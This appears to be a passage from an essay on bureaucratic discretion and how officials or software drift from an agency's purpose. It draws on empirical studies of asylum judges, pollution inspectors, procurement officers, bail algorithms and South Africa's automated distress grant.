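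An official may falsify a record to correct a rule she thinks unjust. Suppose the scheme excludes anyone who has lived in the city for less than a year. A woman who fled a violent husband arrived eleven months ago, and her caseworker knowingly breaks the rule by recording the date as a month earlier. The caseworker may be right that the council would have made an exception, but the false date hides the case from the council, and the case is the best argument for changing the rule.

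Another caseworker believes that public money should reward self-reliance, so he prefers applicants who are looking for work to those who have given up. The council set up the fund to relieve hardship, and he has replaced that purpose with his own. This is drift in the full sense, but a weak criterion makes it hard to detect, because everyone he pays is poor and he never breaks a rule.

A reviewer often cannot tell from the files whether an official has filled a gap in the criteria or replaced their purpose. She would have to know what the council deliberately left open, and its members may disagree about that. It may help to ask the official to write down the working rule and send it to the council. This carries little risk for an official who was filling a gap, but it gives the council a chance to stop one who has replaced the purpose. Officials would find it awkward to include the judgements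 of character that Maynard-Moody and Musheno describe.

### Correcting a sincere official

A caseworker who takes bribes knows he is doing wrong and will probably stop if the risk becomes large enough, but one who thinks she is protecting children has a reason to continue. In the delegation model, an official who cares four times as much about the outcome will stop at the limit only if the penalty is four times as large. Superiors may also find it harder to punish an official whose motives they admire.

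This objection is partly about intensity, and a greedy official can also want money very badly. Unlike a slacker, a zealot values the job for the freedom to shape policy, so a legislature that can take that freedom away has a strong hold over her. But if the legislature does so, it loses the expertise it was getting in return.

Defenders of public-minded discretion reply that officials don't work alone. A reviewer of Brehm and Gates's *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* in the library magazine *Choice* highlights peers' expectations and professional standards among the motives the book found. Their later book, *Teaching, Tasks, and Trust*, argues that middle managers influence front-line staff by teaching and supporting them. Some evidence also counts against the fear that committed officials will rebel when corrected. *Depolicing as Dissent Shirking* examines police forces under investigation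 by the US Department of Justice, where many people expected resentful officers to cut back on their work, and finds no sign that officers policed less proactively.

Colleagues are most useful for restraining an official who departs from the habits of her office, and much less useful when the office itself has departed from its purpose. If the people who stay are mostly zealots, as Gailmard and Patty's model implies, the senior colleagues who train a new caseworker may share the conviction that someone ought to question.

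## What studies of human officials show

Both theories predict that officials with loose criteria will depart from the purpose of their job, so a departure alone doesn't show which theory is right. Researchers also need some evidence of what the official wanted, which files rarely contain. Some therefore compare decisions on cases that ought to be alike. Others change how much freedom officials have and observe how they use it.

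### Similar cases, different judges

An American immigration judge decides whether an asylum applicant has a well-founded fear of persecution, and the decision depends a lot on the judge's view of who is credible and how much fear is enough. *Refugee Roulette* (Schoenholtz, Ramji-Nogales and Schrag, 2007) analysed about 140,000 of these decisions, along with decisions at every level from the first interview to the federal courts of appeals. According to the study, the most important moment in many cases is when a clerk randomly assigns the application to an official. Because of this random assignment, judges in the same court should see a similar mix of applicants over time, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the judges themselves.

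In the Miami court, one judge granted asylum to 88% of Colombian applicants and another to 5%. If each had heard 100 such cases and applied the same standard, their rates would usually have differed by no more than about 14 percentage points. If the two had exchanged files, at least 83 cases in every 100 would have ended differently. Equal rates wouldn't have shown that the judges agreed, because two judges who each grant half their cases may be granting opposite halves.

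Pickens (2019), in *Asylum grant rates by judge's gender and previous work experience*, charted some of the same data and found that female judges granted asylum 54% of the time and male judges 37%. Judges of both sexes granted it more often if they had worked for a non-governmental organisation, and less often if they had worked for the government or the immigration service. These comparisons are weaker than the one within Miami because judges are not assigned to cities at random. If more women sit in cities where applicants have stronger claims, that difference explains part of the gap. The study also found that applicants with lawyers did much better, but lawyers may choose stronger cases.

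The judges' pay doesn't depend on whom they admit, so they lack the obvious private motive. Each judge also seems fairly consistent. In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, Sagun, Şirin and Chen used machine learning to predict the final outcome of asylum cases at an early stage, which would be difficult if judges had no steady habits. Most likely, judges sincerely apply different standards, some of which they may have acquired in earlier jobs. If so, and if the law sets a single standard, at least one of the two Miami judges must be drifting from it. We can't tell which one from the figures, because nobody knows how many of the applicants were really in danger.

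A change in grant rates after an election would be even harder to interpret. Immigration judges work for the Justice Department, and the Attorney General appoints them and can overrule their decisions. Judges who become stricter under a new administration may be following a lawful instruction, or they may be protecting their jobs. The average grant rate can also change because the new Attorney General has hired different judges. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to follow the same judges from one administration to the next.

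Schoenholtz and colleagues proposed better training and more independent appeals rather than quotas for judges. A quota would bring the judges' grant rates together, but they could still disagree about which applicants to admit. In a reply described in Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, the immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky accepted that the disparities were dramatic but warned against drastic remedies.

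### Officials who know where to look

Factory inspectors have a clearer purpose than asylum judges, since researchers can measure pollution. The pollution board in Gujarat, India, was required to inspect every plant at a minimum frequency, but it inspected many of them less often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with 960 industrial plants, in which the researchers worked with the board to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group and had it assign the extra visits at random.

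In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that plants in the experiment's treatment group were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for a violation. But these plants complied with the pollution standards only slightly more than before. The researchers suspected that the extra inspections had gone to the wrong plants, so they built a model of how the regulator chose which plants to inspect and estimated it from 10,000 interactions between plants and the regulator.

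When officials could choose which plants to inspect, they concentrated heavily on the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues found that half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while the plants officials expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations, the inspections officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections, even though the officials had poor information about pollution.

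An inspector can often choose the wrong plant and still remove far more pollution than random visits would. Suppose that 10 plants in 100 are very dirty, and that a visit to one of them removes 10 units of pollution, while a visit to any other plant removes 1. A random visit removes 1.9 units on average. An inspector who picks a very dirty plant only half the time removes an average of 5.5 units per visit, nearly three times as much.

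The threefold figure depends on the model, since the board never ran a year of purely random inspections. But the experiment gives good reason to believe that inspectors targeted dirtier plants, because the random visits showed what they found when they didn't choose where to go. The officials had broken the rule about minimum visits in a way that served the purpose of the law. This looks public-minded. A corrupt inspector might also prefer dirty plants, because they would pay the largest bribes, but if bribes had been the main aim, the chosen visits would probably not have produced so much more abatement.

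Caseworkers for homeless families in St. Louis, Missouri, had to decide both who was worst off and who would gain most from help. In *Discretionary Trees*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023) studied about 12,500 households that first entered the city's homeless services between 2007 and 2014. Agencies had no formula for assigning help in those years. Caseworkers could send households to services including emergency shelter and transitional housing, which is more intensive than shelter and generally better at preventing a return to homelessness.

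The researchers first trained short decision trees, each a chain of at most four yes-or-no questions about a household, to predict what caseworkers would do. They scored each tree by how often it ranked a household that received a service above one that did not, so guessing would score 0.5. The short trees scored 0.76 for emergency shelter and 0.87 for transitional housing, which fits Lipsky's claim that overworked officials rely on routines. A more complex model scored about 0.94 for both.

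Pokharel and colleagues conclude that caseworkers decided consistently, with little arbitrariness, but consistent decisions can still be unfair. The simple rules tended to assign male heads of household to transitional housing and female ones to shelters, perhaps because of differences in health or addiction that the trees did not use. Some of the predictability may also come from the services' admission rules rather than the caseworkers.

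The caseworker's choice differed from the short trees' prediction in 3,065 cases, about a quarter of the total, and the researchers treated these cases as discretion. They examined 688 households that got transitional housing when the trees predicted a shelter, and 749 that got a shelter when the trees predicted transitional housing. They compared each group with 1,000 random groups of the same size, drawn from all households with the same prediction.

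Both groups were less vulnerable than would be expected by chance, so caseworkers mostly followed the routine for the most vulnerable households. The caseworkers had no official vulnerability score to override. Federal policy required such scores only later, and the researchers built one from the records.

They also estimated how much each household would gain from transitional housing. If a family has a 40% chance of returning to homelessness after a shelter and a 25% chance after transitional housing, its gain is 15 percentage points. The 688 households that caseworkers moved up stood to gain significantly more than the random groups did, but the 749 they moved down did not stand to lose significantly less. Caseworkers had never seen these estimates, so they seem to have used their own judgement to find people for whom the better service would make a difference.

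Funders judged local agencies partly by how many households they got out of homelessness, so a less flattering explanation is that caseworkers chose people who would make their agencies look good. The easiest way to do that would be to pick households likely to stay housed whatever help they received. These households would have a small gain, because their chance of returning to homelessness is low after either service. The households caseworkers chose had a large gain, which suggests a public-minded motive, although an agency that cared only about its total results would choose much the same households.

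The evidence is weaker than in Gujarat because nobody assigned households to services at random. The estimated gains come from a statistical model of past records. If caseworkers gave transitional housing to people whose determination they noticed in an interview, some of the gains attributed to the housing may be due to that determination. A caseworker may also have departed from the prediction only because every transitional bed was full that day. Federal guidelines often prioritized the most vulnerable, so a household that lost a place to a less vulnerable one could reasonably complain that the caseworker had pursued a different goal.

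### Buyers with more freedom

In one study of government purchasing, procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan, paid less when the government gave them more authority. In another, Hungarian public agencies with more authority seem to have paid more.

The Punjab officers bought ordinary supplies such as paper and cleaning products for schools, clinics and other offices. Before an officer could pay a supplier, a monitor in the Accountant General's office had to approve the paperwork, and could ask for more documents or delay the bill. In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 688 offices in 26 districts into four groups, and 587 took part. The first group carried on as before. Officers in the second gained autonomy. They could spend about $1,000 in cash without prior approval, and the monitor could demand only the documents on a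 fixed list. Officers in the third competed for bonuses of up to two months' salary for getting good value. Officers in the fourth got the same autonomy and also competed for bonuses.

The researchers compared over 21,000 purchases of 25 common goods. Autonomy lowered the price of the same goods by about 9%, while bonuses alone lowered it by about 3%, too little to distinguish from no effect. Officers did not save money by buying worse goods, and the researchers visited offices at random to check the descriptions that officers entered. Autonomy also did not lead to more purchases at scandalously high prices. If officers had mainly wanted the extra freedom in order to steal, prices should have risen.

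The results depended on the monitor. Offices lose any unspent budget when the financial year ends in June, so a monitor who holds bills back until then has considerable power over an officer. The researchers treated a high share of purchases approved in June as a sign that a district had a bad monitor. Autonomy made no difference where the share was below 22%, but cut prices by about 13% on average where it was higher. Bonuses showed the opposite pattern and had no effect where the share was above 48%, because an officer cannot earn a bonus for low prices when the monitor keeps them high.

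The paper explains this with a model in which officers and monitors can each be good or bad, and bad ones may be corrupt or just slow. In its numerical example, a good officer pays 100 for an item when working alone or under a good monitor, and 135 under a bad monitor. A bad officer pays 123 alone, 113 under a good monitor and 138 under a bad one.

Autonomy can lower prices even when many officers are bad, if the monitors are no better. Suppose half the officers are bad. If every monitor is good, supervision lowers the average price from 111.5 to 106.5. If half the monitors are also bad, the average price under supervision is 121.5, and abolishing supervision saves about 8%. Supervision raises the average price once more than one monitor in six is bad.

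The officers in Punjab probably acted partly in their own interest. They spent 16% more time on purchasing once they had autonomy and 14% more when they could win bonuses, so they had not been doing their best before. They also told the researchers that incomplete paperwork would damage their careers more often than overpaying would. But the monitors departed further from the government's purpose, and they did so for private benefit, if that includes having less work to do. The study cannot show how much of the delay came from monitors who wanted bribes and how much from monitors who were slow. The researchers also decided to compare monitors only after the experiment had begun and they had talked with participants, so that comparison needs repeating elsewhere.

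Until 2011, Hungarian agencies had to hold an open auction for most contracts. A reform that year let them invite at least three firms of their choosing instead when they expected a contract to be worth less than 25 million forints (about $90,000). Szucs (2017), in *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, examined about 51,000 contracts, excluding construction, from 2009 to 2014. Officials estimated a contract's value themselves before choosing the procedure. After the reform, many estimates clustered just below the limit, which had not happened before. The Hungarian investigative outlet Atlatszo found firms submitting bids of 24,999,999 forints.

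Szucs measured price as the winning bid relative to the official estimate. At the limit, contracts awarded by invitation were about 9% more expensive, and the winning firms were about 32% less productive. But the two sets of contracts were not comparable, because agencies had chosen which side of the limit to be on, and careless or corrupt agencies might have picked poor suppliers even in an auction. After correcting for this in two ways, Szucs estimated that discretion raised prices by 6% to 8% and lowered the winners' productivity by 10% to 12%. About two thirds of the apparent damage to productivity therefore came from which agencies and contracts moved below the limit, rather than from discretion.

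The price figure can also rise without the agency paying any more than it otherwise would have. If an official expects to pay 27 million but writes down an estimate of 24.9 million to avoid an auction, the price rises relative to the estimate. The productivity result doesn't have this problem, because Szucs took it from the firms' accounts for the years before the new government came to power.

Officials might avoid auctions for good reasons, such as getting supplies to a hospital sooner. To test for favouritism, Szucs used a list of ties between political parties and the 500 firms that had earned most from public contracts. More contracts clustered below the limit when a firm tied to the governing party was bidding. He estimated that officials would then give up 25 percentage points more of a contract's value to avoid the auction. Firms with such ties were also about 28 percentage points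 more likely to win when they bid by invitation than when they bid at auction, though this difference is not adjusted for how agencies chose their side of the limit.

An official who only wanted speed would have no reason to care about a bidder's party. This is the best evidence in any of these studies for a private preference, but it doesn't show that anyone took a bribe. Not all the contracts in the cluster were political, since officials also kept estimates below the limit when no connected firm was bidding, perhaps to save themselves work. The published version, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2024), reaches the same conclusions about prices, productivity and connected firms.

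Studies of other countries partly agree. Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025) found in *Discretion and political favoritism* that Czech construction contracts were concentrated around similar limits. In Italy, Baltrunaite, Giorgiantonio and colleagues found in *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement* that politically connected firms won a larger share of municipal works after a reform widened officials' discretion, and that the winners were less productive. But Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues, using confidential police and court information on suspected corruption, found in *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement* that a large increase in discretionary procedures in Italy led to only a minimal increase in contracts for suspect firms. The two Italian findings are compatible, because an official can favour a well-connected firm without committing a crime.

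### When discretion helped and when officials abused it

Much of the difference between Punjab and Hungary is due to the kind of control that the new discretion replaced. In Punjab, it replaced approval by another official, who had interests of his own, while in Hungary it replaced open auctions, which let outsiders compete and made it harder for an official to pick the winner in advance. An agency considering more discretion should therefore ask both how well the present control works and whether its officials are honest.

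The Punjab officers still faced other constraints. For most purchases they had to obtain three quotes and take the cheapest, they controlled limited cash, and auditors examined their spending after year-end. They bought standard goods, so an auditor could compare the prices two offices had paid for the same item, though these often differed considerably. In an article for VoxDev, the researchers recommend combining more autonomy with rigorous audits afterwards. Hungarian officials, by contrast, could choose which firms to invite on contracts worth many times more.

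Hungarian officials could also choose how much discretion they had by lowering a contract's estimated value, whereas the Punjab researchers assigned autonomy by lottery. When officials can choose, those who most want discretion may be the wrong people to have it. In Szucs's data, the agencies that moved contracts below the limit tended to be those that would have hired less productive firms even through an auction.

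Where discretion served the public in Gujarat and St. Louis, officials knew something that a fixed schedule or a four-question rule left out. But local knowledge is of little use if the person who has it depends on the people he judges. In *Truth telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied private environmental auditors, also in Gujarat, who were chosen and paid by the plants they audited. These auditors misreported emissions, while independent auditors reported them more accurately.

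The general quality of a country's government is a less reliable guide. Hoekman and Tas, in *Discretion and Public Procurement Outcomes*, expect countries in the Middle East and North Africa with less effective governments to benefit more from restricting discretion in purchasing. Bandiera and colleagues cite a comparison across countries in which strict purchasing laws worked in most poor countries and did harm in richer ones. Yet in Punjab, loosening the rules helped most where administration was worst, because the monitors were part of that administration.

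Asylum judges have few of the advantages that made discretion work elsewhere. An inspector can find out whether a factory became cleaner, and a caseworker may see a family come back. But an immigration judge who wrongly refuses an applicant will probably never hear what happened to that person, so even a sincere judge can keep the same mistaken standard for an entire career. Appeals help if the appeal judges apply a more consistent standard than the first judges, but appeal judges have no better way of learning who was in danger.

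The experiments were also too short to change who takes these jobs, so the 9% saving came from officers who had joined before anyone offered them the cash. Bandiera and colleagues warn that permanent autonomy might attract officers who want to exploit it, although reducing monitors' power might also drive away monitors who want bribes.

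## The view that fixed rules and trained scores prevent drift

Some scholars think an agency can prevent drift by moving decisions from officials to software, because a computer program has no relatives, party or career. Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019) use the term "artificial discretion" for software that assists or replaces officials in making these decisions. In *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, they list five failings of human decision-making that they expect artificial intelligence to reduce: poor predictions, uneven quality, bias, corruption and high labour costs. Quality can vary between officials, as in the Miami asylum court, or within one official's work when that person is tired or upset.

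### The case for software

American courts distrust, on constitutional grounds, statutes that let private parties make binding rules, because private parties have their own interests. The legal scholars Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argue in *Regulating by Robot* that software has no such interests and pursues whatever objective authorised officials give it. They compare it to the thermometer that a food regulator uses to decide how cold to store fish. Software also needs a stated objective before it can work. Courts have let Congress give agencies no more guidance than to act in the "public interest", so Coglianese and Lehr argue that a precise, measurable goal should satisfy them too. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, suggests that algorithms may prove "more faithful agents of democratic institutions".

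Coded rules and trained scores limit drift in different ways. In the delegation model described earlier, the legislature lost an average of 1/3 under a fixed rule because the rule did not adjust to conditions. A trained score can adjust to them. Suppose it estimates conditions with an average squared error of 0.09 and its target is set to the legislature's target of 0. The legislature then loses an average of 0.09, as it would with a fully informed official whose preferred outcome is 0.3. If someone instead sets the score's target to 0.3, the average loss is 0.18, half from estimation error and half from the shifted target.

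Software also treats like cases alike, at least when they look alike on the form, because two applicants with the same entries get the same score whichever official is on duty.

An agency can also test the software before using it to decide cases. It holds back old files whose outcomes it knows, runs the program on them and counts the mistakes. Suppose 200 of 1,000 past applicants later lost their homes, and the program flags 150 of them along with 80 of the other 800. It has missed a quarter of the people in need and wrongly flagged a tenth of the rest. An agency may never have worked out either figure for its caseworkers.

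Coglianese and Lehr think low error rates would help an agency in court. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court let the government stop disability benefits without first holding a hearing, partly because appeals reversed only 3.3% of decisions. But reversals are a poor measure of error, since many people who wrongly lose a benefit never appeal. Judges also disagree about how much error is acceptable. One court called an error rate of 18.96% slight, while another treated 11.67% as high. Testing a system on old files is also useful only if new applicants resemble the old ones.

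### Which tasks suit a machine

Young and colleagues would automate tasks that need little discretion, such as issuing parking tickets, and possibly tasks that some officials do much better than others. If a task is loosely structured, data are scarce or success is hard to define, they would use software only to support an official. They admit that nobody knows how much discretion a task must involve before people do it better. They also expect software to be cheaper at any task it can complete, so an agency short of money has a reason to automate too much.

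Some tasks meet one of these conditions and fail another. Asylum judges differ widely in their decisions, which favours automation. But nobody finds out which refused applicants were in danger, so there are no reliable outcomes to train software on.

Coglianese and Lehr are most confident about predictions that guide choices the law already leaves to an agency. Because some agencies send inspectors to sites at random, Coglianese and Lehr see little legal difficulty in using a score to pick the riskiest pipelines instead. It would be fairer to compare the score with inspectors who choose sites themselves, and those in Gujarat appear to have done much better than random visits. Coglianese and Lehr are more cautious about using predictions to make rules. A model may link older age to less crime without showing that age is the reason, but the case for a new rule depends on what the rule would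 cause. They also think the most important regulatory decisions involve too many value judgements for anyone to express them as a mathematical objective.

### From a vague goal to a score

Suppose the city wants software to rank applicants to its hardship fund by "greatest need". Software cannot learn to predict need directly, so staff must choose an outcome that the files record, such as eviction within a year. This choice already leaves out part of the fund's purpose, because a pensioner who owns her flat but cannot afford to heat it is in need but has almost no risk of eviction.

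The staff then choose which records to use, and past decisions can distort those records. Suppose families with heavy rent arrears have a 60% chance of eviction without a grant and a 20% chance with one, while other applicants have a 30% chance without one. If earlier caseworkers gave grants to all the families with heavy arrears and nobody else, the recorded eviction rates will be 20% for those families and 30% for everyone else. Software trained on these records may rank the neediest families last because the grants lowered their eviction rate. Using only the records of refused applicants would not help, since none of them had heavy arrears.

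Next, the software fits a model to the records. It goes through them repeatedly to reduce its errors, adjusting how it combines income, arrears and perhaps hundreds of other details. Coglianese and Lehr warn that afterwards nobody can readily say why a person received a particular score.

Finally, the city needs a cut-off. If the number of grants is fixed, the budget determines it. If the budget is open, the city has to compare two kinds of mistake. Suppose that refusing someone who will be evicted is four times as bad as paying someone who won't be. For an applicant whose risk of eviction is *p*, refusal has an expected harm of 4*p* and payment has an expected harm of 1 − *p*, so the city should pay whenever *p* is above 1/5. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the cut-off would be 1/2. Coglianese and Lehr point out that many agencies have never put such moral judgements into numbers,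 and that an agency could deliberately set the ratio to suit its own costs.

Once the city has made these choices, a caseworker can no longer improperly add her neighbours to the list. But if the council also cared about cold and hunger, which the chosen outcome leaves out, every list will drift from the council's purpose in the same direction, even if nobody wanted that. The software keeps decisions consistent with the outcome the staff chose, which helps only as far as that outcome matches the purpose of the fund.

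### The New York bail study

Bail suits a score better than hardship does because New York law specifies the outcome to predict. When deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, a judge may consider only whether the defendant will return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared judges with software, using data on 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on information that judges also had, such as the current charge and criminal record, but left out race. They then tested it on cases they had kept out of the training data.

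In a 2017 draft, Kleinberg and colleagues reported that the model gave the riskiest 1% of defendants a 62.6% chance of failing to appear. Judges released almost half of them, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

The judges might have known the risk and accepted it. To test this, the researchers compared lenient judges with stricter ones, who saw similar defendants because the court's schedule largely determined who heard each case. If judges ranked defendants by risk as the model did, a stricter judge would jail everyone a lenient one would, plus the riskiest of the rest. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed more people than the most lenient fifth. They could have drawn all of these additional people from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third came from that group.

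Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it from the records of similar defendants whom judges had released. By this estimate, ranking everyone by predicted risk would have cut failures to appear by 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by 41.8% with no more failures to appear. When the researchers later calculated a worst case, in effect assuming that every jailed defendant would have failed to appear, these reductions fell to 14.4% and 18.5%.

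Judges may also care about other things, regardless of what the statute allows. Kleinberg and colleagues found that a score trained only on failure to appear would also have reduced violent crime, and that the city could have jailed a smaller percentage of Black and Hispanic defendants at the same time. These results answer two of the most obvious objections, but the study doesn't cover everything a judge decides. The researchers left out whether to set bail and how much to ask for, according to *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a digest of the study from the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance.

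They also trained a second model to predict what judges would do, then simulated releasing defendants in the order of its predictions. The simulated decisions were much better than the judges' actual ones. When judges departed from their usual pattern, perhaps because of their mood or a defendant's appearance, they mostly made worse decisions. Much of this variation looks like inconsistency rather than drift. The study is therefore good evidence that a score could make bail decisions more accurate, but weaker evidence that it would stop officials from pursuing their own purposes.

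### What happened when judges received scores

The economist Ashesh Rambachan developed a test to separate judges' mistakes from their preferences. It checks whether a judge with accurate predictions and consistent preferences could have made the decisions on record. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) applied this test to the New York data, allowing for some information that only the judge had. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Rambachan found that at least 32% of the city's judges failed, though algorithms would not necessarily produce better results. The judges who passed may also be making mistakes, but their records don't prove it.

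None of these judges had seen the model's scores. Kleinberg and colleagues expected courts to use scores as advice that judges might not always follow. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consult a risk score much simpler than the New York model. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar Megan Stevenson examined more than a million Kentucky cases and found only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. Failures to appear and pretrial crime also increased.

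Virginia gives judges risk scores when they sentence people for serious crimes. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the score rated as high-risk. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for less blame, so the judges were serving a purpose that the score left out. A researcher who looked only at reoffending would have counted their leniency as a mistake.

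Other officials also use scores selectively. Snow interviewed front-line officials for *From satisficing to artificing* and found that most combined the tool with their own judgement, some ignored it, and few simply deferred to it. Ignoring a score can be sensible. American courts have consulted the commercial risk score COMPAS for more than a million defendants. It uses over 130 undisclosed variables, but according to *Psychological AI*, it predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

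### Exceptional cases and the rule against fettering

A score can use only what the form records, and the form may have no box where the woman who fled a violent husband can explain why she misses the one-year requirement. *AI and bureaucratic discretion* (2023) compares AI systems in government to indifferent bureaucrats and warns that they can make an agency's moral outlook too uniform. Among fifty caseworkers, she might have met one who would ask the council for an exception, but software will refuse her at every desk. This uniformity also makes the problem easier to find and fix, provided someone hears about her case.

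Courts in England and other common-law countries do not allow an authority to "fetter" a statutory discretion by following a policy so rigidly that it refuses to consider exceptions. *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970) concerned a government policy of refusing grants for any item of new industrial equipment that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders but received no grant for them because each cost only about £20.

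The House of Lords upheld the refusal. Lord Reid accepted that an authority with many similar applications may develop a policy precise enough to count as a rule, as long as it will still listen to anyone who has something new to say. Officials had considered the company's arguments before rejecting them. On this reasoning, the government could have put the £25 limit into software if someone still read the objections and had the power to act on them. It probably could not have let the software refuse every cheaper item automatically and ignored any objections. This requirement to listen applies where a statute gives the authority discretion, so it would not apply if Parliament had written the £25 limit into the Act.

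Calo and Citron (2021) object more broadly in *The Automated Administrative State* that an agency weakens the reason for giving it power when it relies on software its own officials cannot explain. Legislatures give agencies power because agencies are supposed to have expertise and judgement that legislatures lack. Coglianese and Lehr think officials keep enough control, since they set the objective and can switch the system off, but switching it off does little for one applicant with an unusual case.

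Defenders of automation reply that officials follow rules anyway, often without writing them down. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai stress that human judgement and group decisions are also prone to well-known errors and biases. For them, the choice is between digital algorithms and existing human procedures, which are algorithms of a kind. The largely predictable choices of the St. Louis caseworkers support this view. An unwritten routine can also fetter discretion, and it is harder for an applicant to challenge than a published score.

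Departures from routine are harder for defenders of this view to explain. The St. Louis caseworkers seem to have departed from routine well in some cases, while New York judges mostly did worse when they departed from their usual pattern. An agency that keeps an official to hear exceptions therefore can't assume that she will improve on the score. The agency also has to tell her when to overrule the score, and "exceptional" is as weak a criterion as "greatest need".

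## The view that software moves discretion to designers, managers and vendors

Some scholars argue that automation shifts discretion from officials to the programmers, managers and companies behind the software, who make their choices earlier and further from the applicant. This argument for "system-level discretion" is a reply to defenders of automation, who want software to take choices away from officials who might misuse them.

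### From the counter to the design office

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued that as software took over decisions, officials' discretion passed to the people who turned the law into decision trees. They described three stages. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet applicants and decide their cases. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle each case, but a computer program guides them. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software decides and officials rarely touch an individual file. Dutch speeding fines had reached this last stage. A camera photographed the car, and software found the owner and issued the fine. The remaining staff designed the system, managed it, or dealt with questions and complaints. Bovens and Zouridis worried that nobody supervised the people who wrote the decision trees as closely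 as constitutional tradition requires.

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that programmers alter the law while encoding it, usually without meaning to. They may misread a rule, or reduce a question of judgement to a yes or no. Her main example was Colorado's benefits system, into which programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules between 2004 and 2007. One denied food stamps to people with drug convictions whom Colorado law did not exclude. Another made caseworkers ask applicants whether they were beggars, although no law required this. An agency normally has to announce a new rule and hear objections, but it does neither when a programmer creates one by accident.

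Many of Citron's examples are errors rather than drift, because a reviewer could show that the code was wrong by checking it against the statute. Bovens and Zouridis focus on designers whose choices are harder to correct, because the law often allows several answers.

Goldsmith and Yang class Bovens and Zouridis with the scholars who think computers curtail discretion. That is accurate for front-line officials but leaves out the designers. Goldsmith and Yang themselves argue that AI redistributes discretion, which allows for movement in several directions. In two Swedish municipalities, software proposes decisions on social assistance, but caseworkers keep the final say. When Brazil's environmental police moved from patrols to screens and GPS, their commanders could watch and assess choices they could not see before. Swiss employment advisers who received a score for each client's job prospects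 still chose whom to help, but the score nudged them towards clients who were easier to place.

The stronger claim, that front-line staff lose all discretion, therefore holds mainly where the software itself issues the decision. South Africa built such a system for millions of its poorest people.

### South Africa's distress grant

The South African government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 to help working-age adults through the covid-19 pandemic. The grant first paid R350 a month and now pays R370, about US$23. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley describes it as the country's first large, fully digital grant programme. An applicant must have "insufficient means", a standard that the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) applies through automated checks.

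At first SASSA checked applicants against government databases, which were often out of date. According to allAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa*, 2.1 million of the first 3.3 million rejections were made because the applicant appeared in the unemployment insurance database. SASSA later said that up to 85% of those 2.1 million rejections, or about 1.8 million, may have been wrong.

In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court of South Africa set out the history of regulations that the minister issued in April 2022. People could now apply only online, and the income limit fell from R595 a month to R350. SASSA had each applicant's bank check their income against the limit, and the bank's answer was final if it conflicted with the databases. The limit rose to R624 that August, after the civil society group Black Sash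 went to court and the government settled.

The bank test compares the money that entered an account during the month with the limit, regardless of why it arrived. Suppose two sisters each earn R400 a month from casual work, and one sends the other R300 to buy food for both. The second sister's account shows R700 coming in, so the software refuses her, although the sisters together have no more money than before. In Daily Maverick, a South African news site, lawyers for a group that later joined the case gave the example of an unemployed person who loses the grant after relatives pay money into his account for an aunt's funeral.

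Between March and April 2022, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The bank test may not have caused most of this fall, because applications fell just as steeply, from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, and the share approved stayed at about 69%. Everyone had to reapply, and the online form may have kept out people without a phone or a data connection. By March 2023 applications had recovered to 14 million, and SASSA approved 8.3 million of them, or 59%, even though the income limit was higher by then. This lower approval rate is better evidence that the checks were turning more people away, unless the new applicants were better off.

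The Department of Social Development said it had introduced the test to stay within a budget of R44 billion, enough for 10.5 million people. The new rules went further than that aim required. At R350 a month, 5.6 million grants cost about R23.5 billion a year, just over half the budget. The Treasury then reduced the next year's budget to R36 billion because SASSA was approving fewer people. allAfrica's *SRD Grant Extended for Another Year, Minister Announces* reports that the Treasury made a smaller cut for a similar reason in October 2026, from R36.9 billion to R35.6 billion. If barriers keep eligible people out, the low number of approvals can become a reason to shrink the budget.

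The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court in July 2023. Kelle Howson, a researcher at the institute, argues in Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people* (2026) that the Treasury set the budget without estimating how many people were in need, and that officials then added barriers until the number of recipients fitted the budget.

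On 23 January 2025 Judge Twala ruled for the applicants on almost every point. He ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices. He held that "income" means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, so a gift or a one-off payment does not count. He struck down the database checks, the bank test, and a rule that prevented rejected applicants from submitting new evidence on appeal. He gave the government four months to produce a plan for raising the grant and the income limit. He found that the government had persisted with the bank test to reduce the number of recipients and so the cost. He noted that SASSA itself had described the test in its reports as "a blunt instrument and inhuman".

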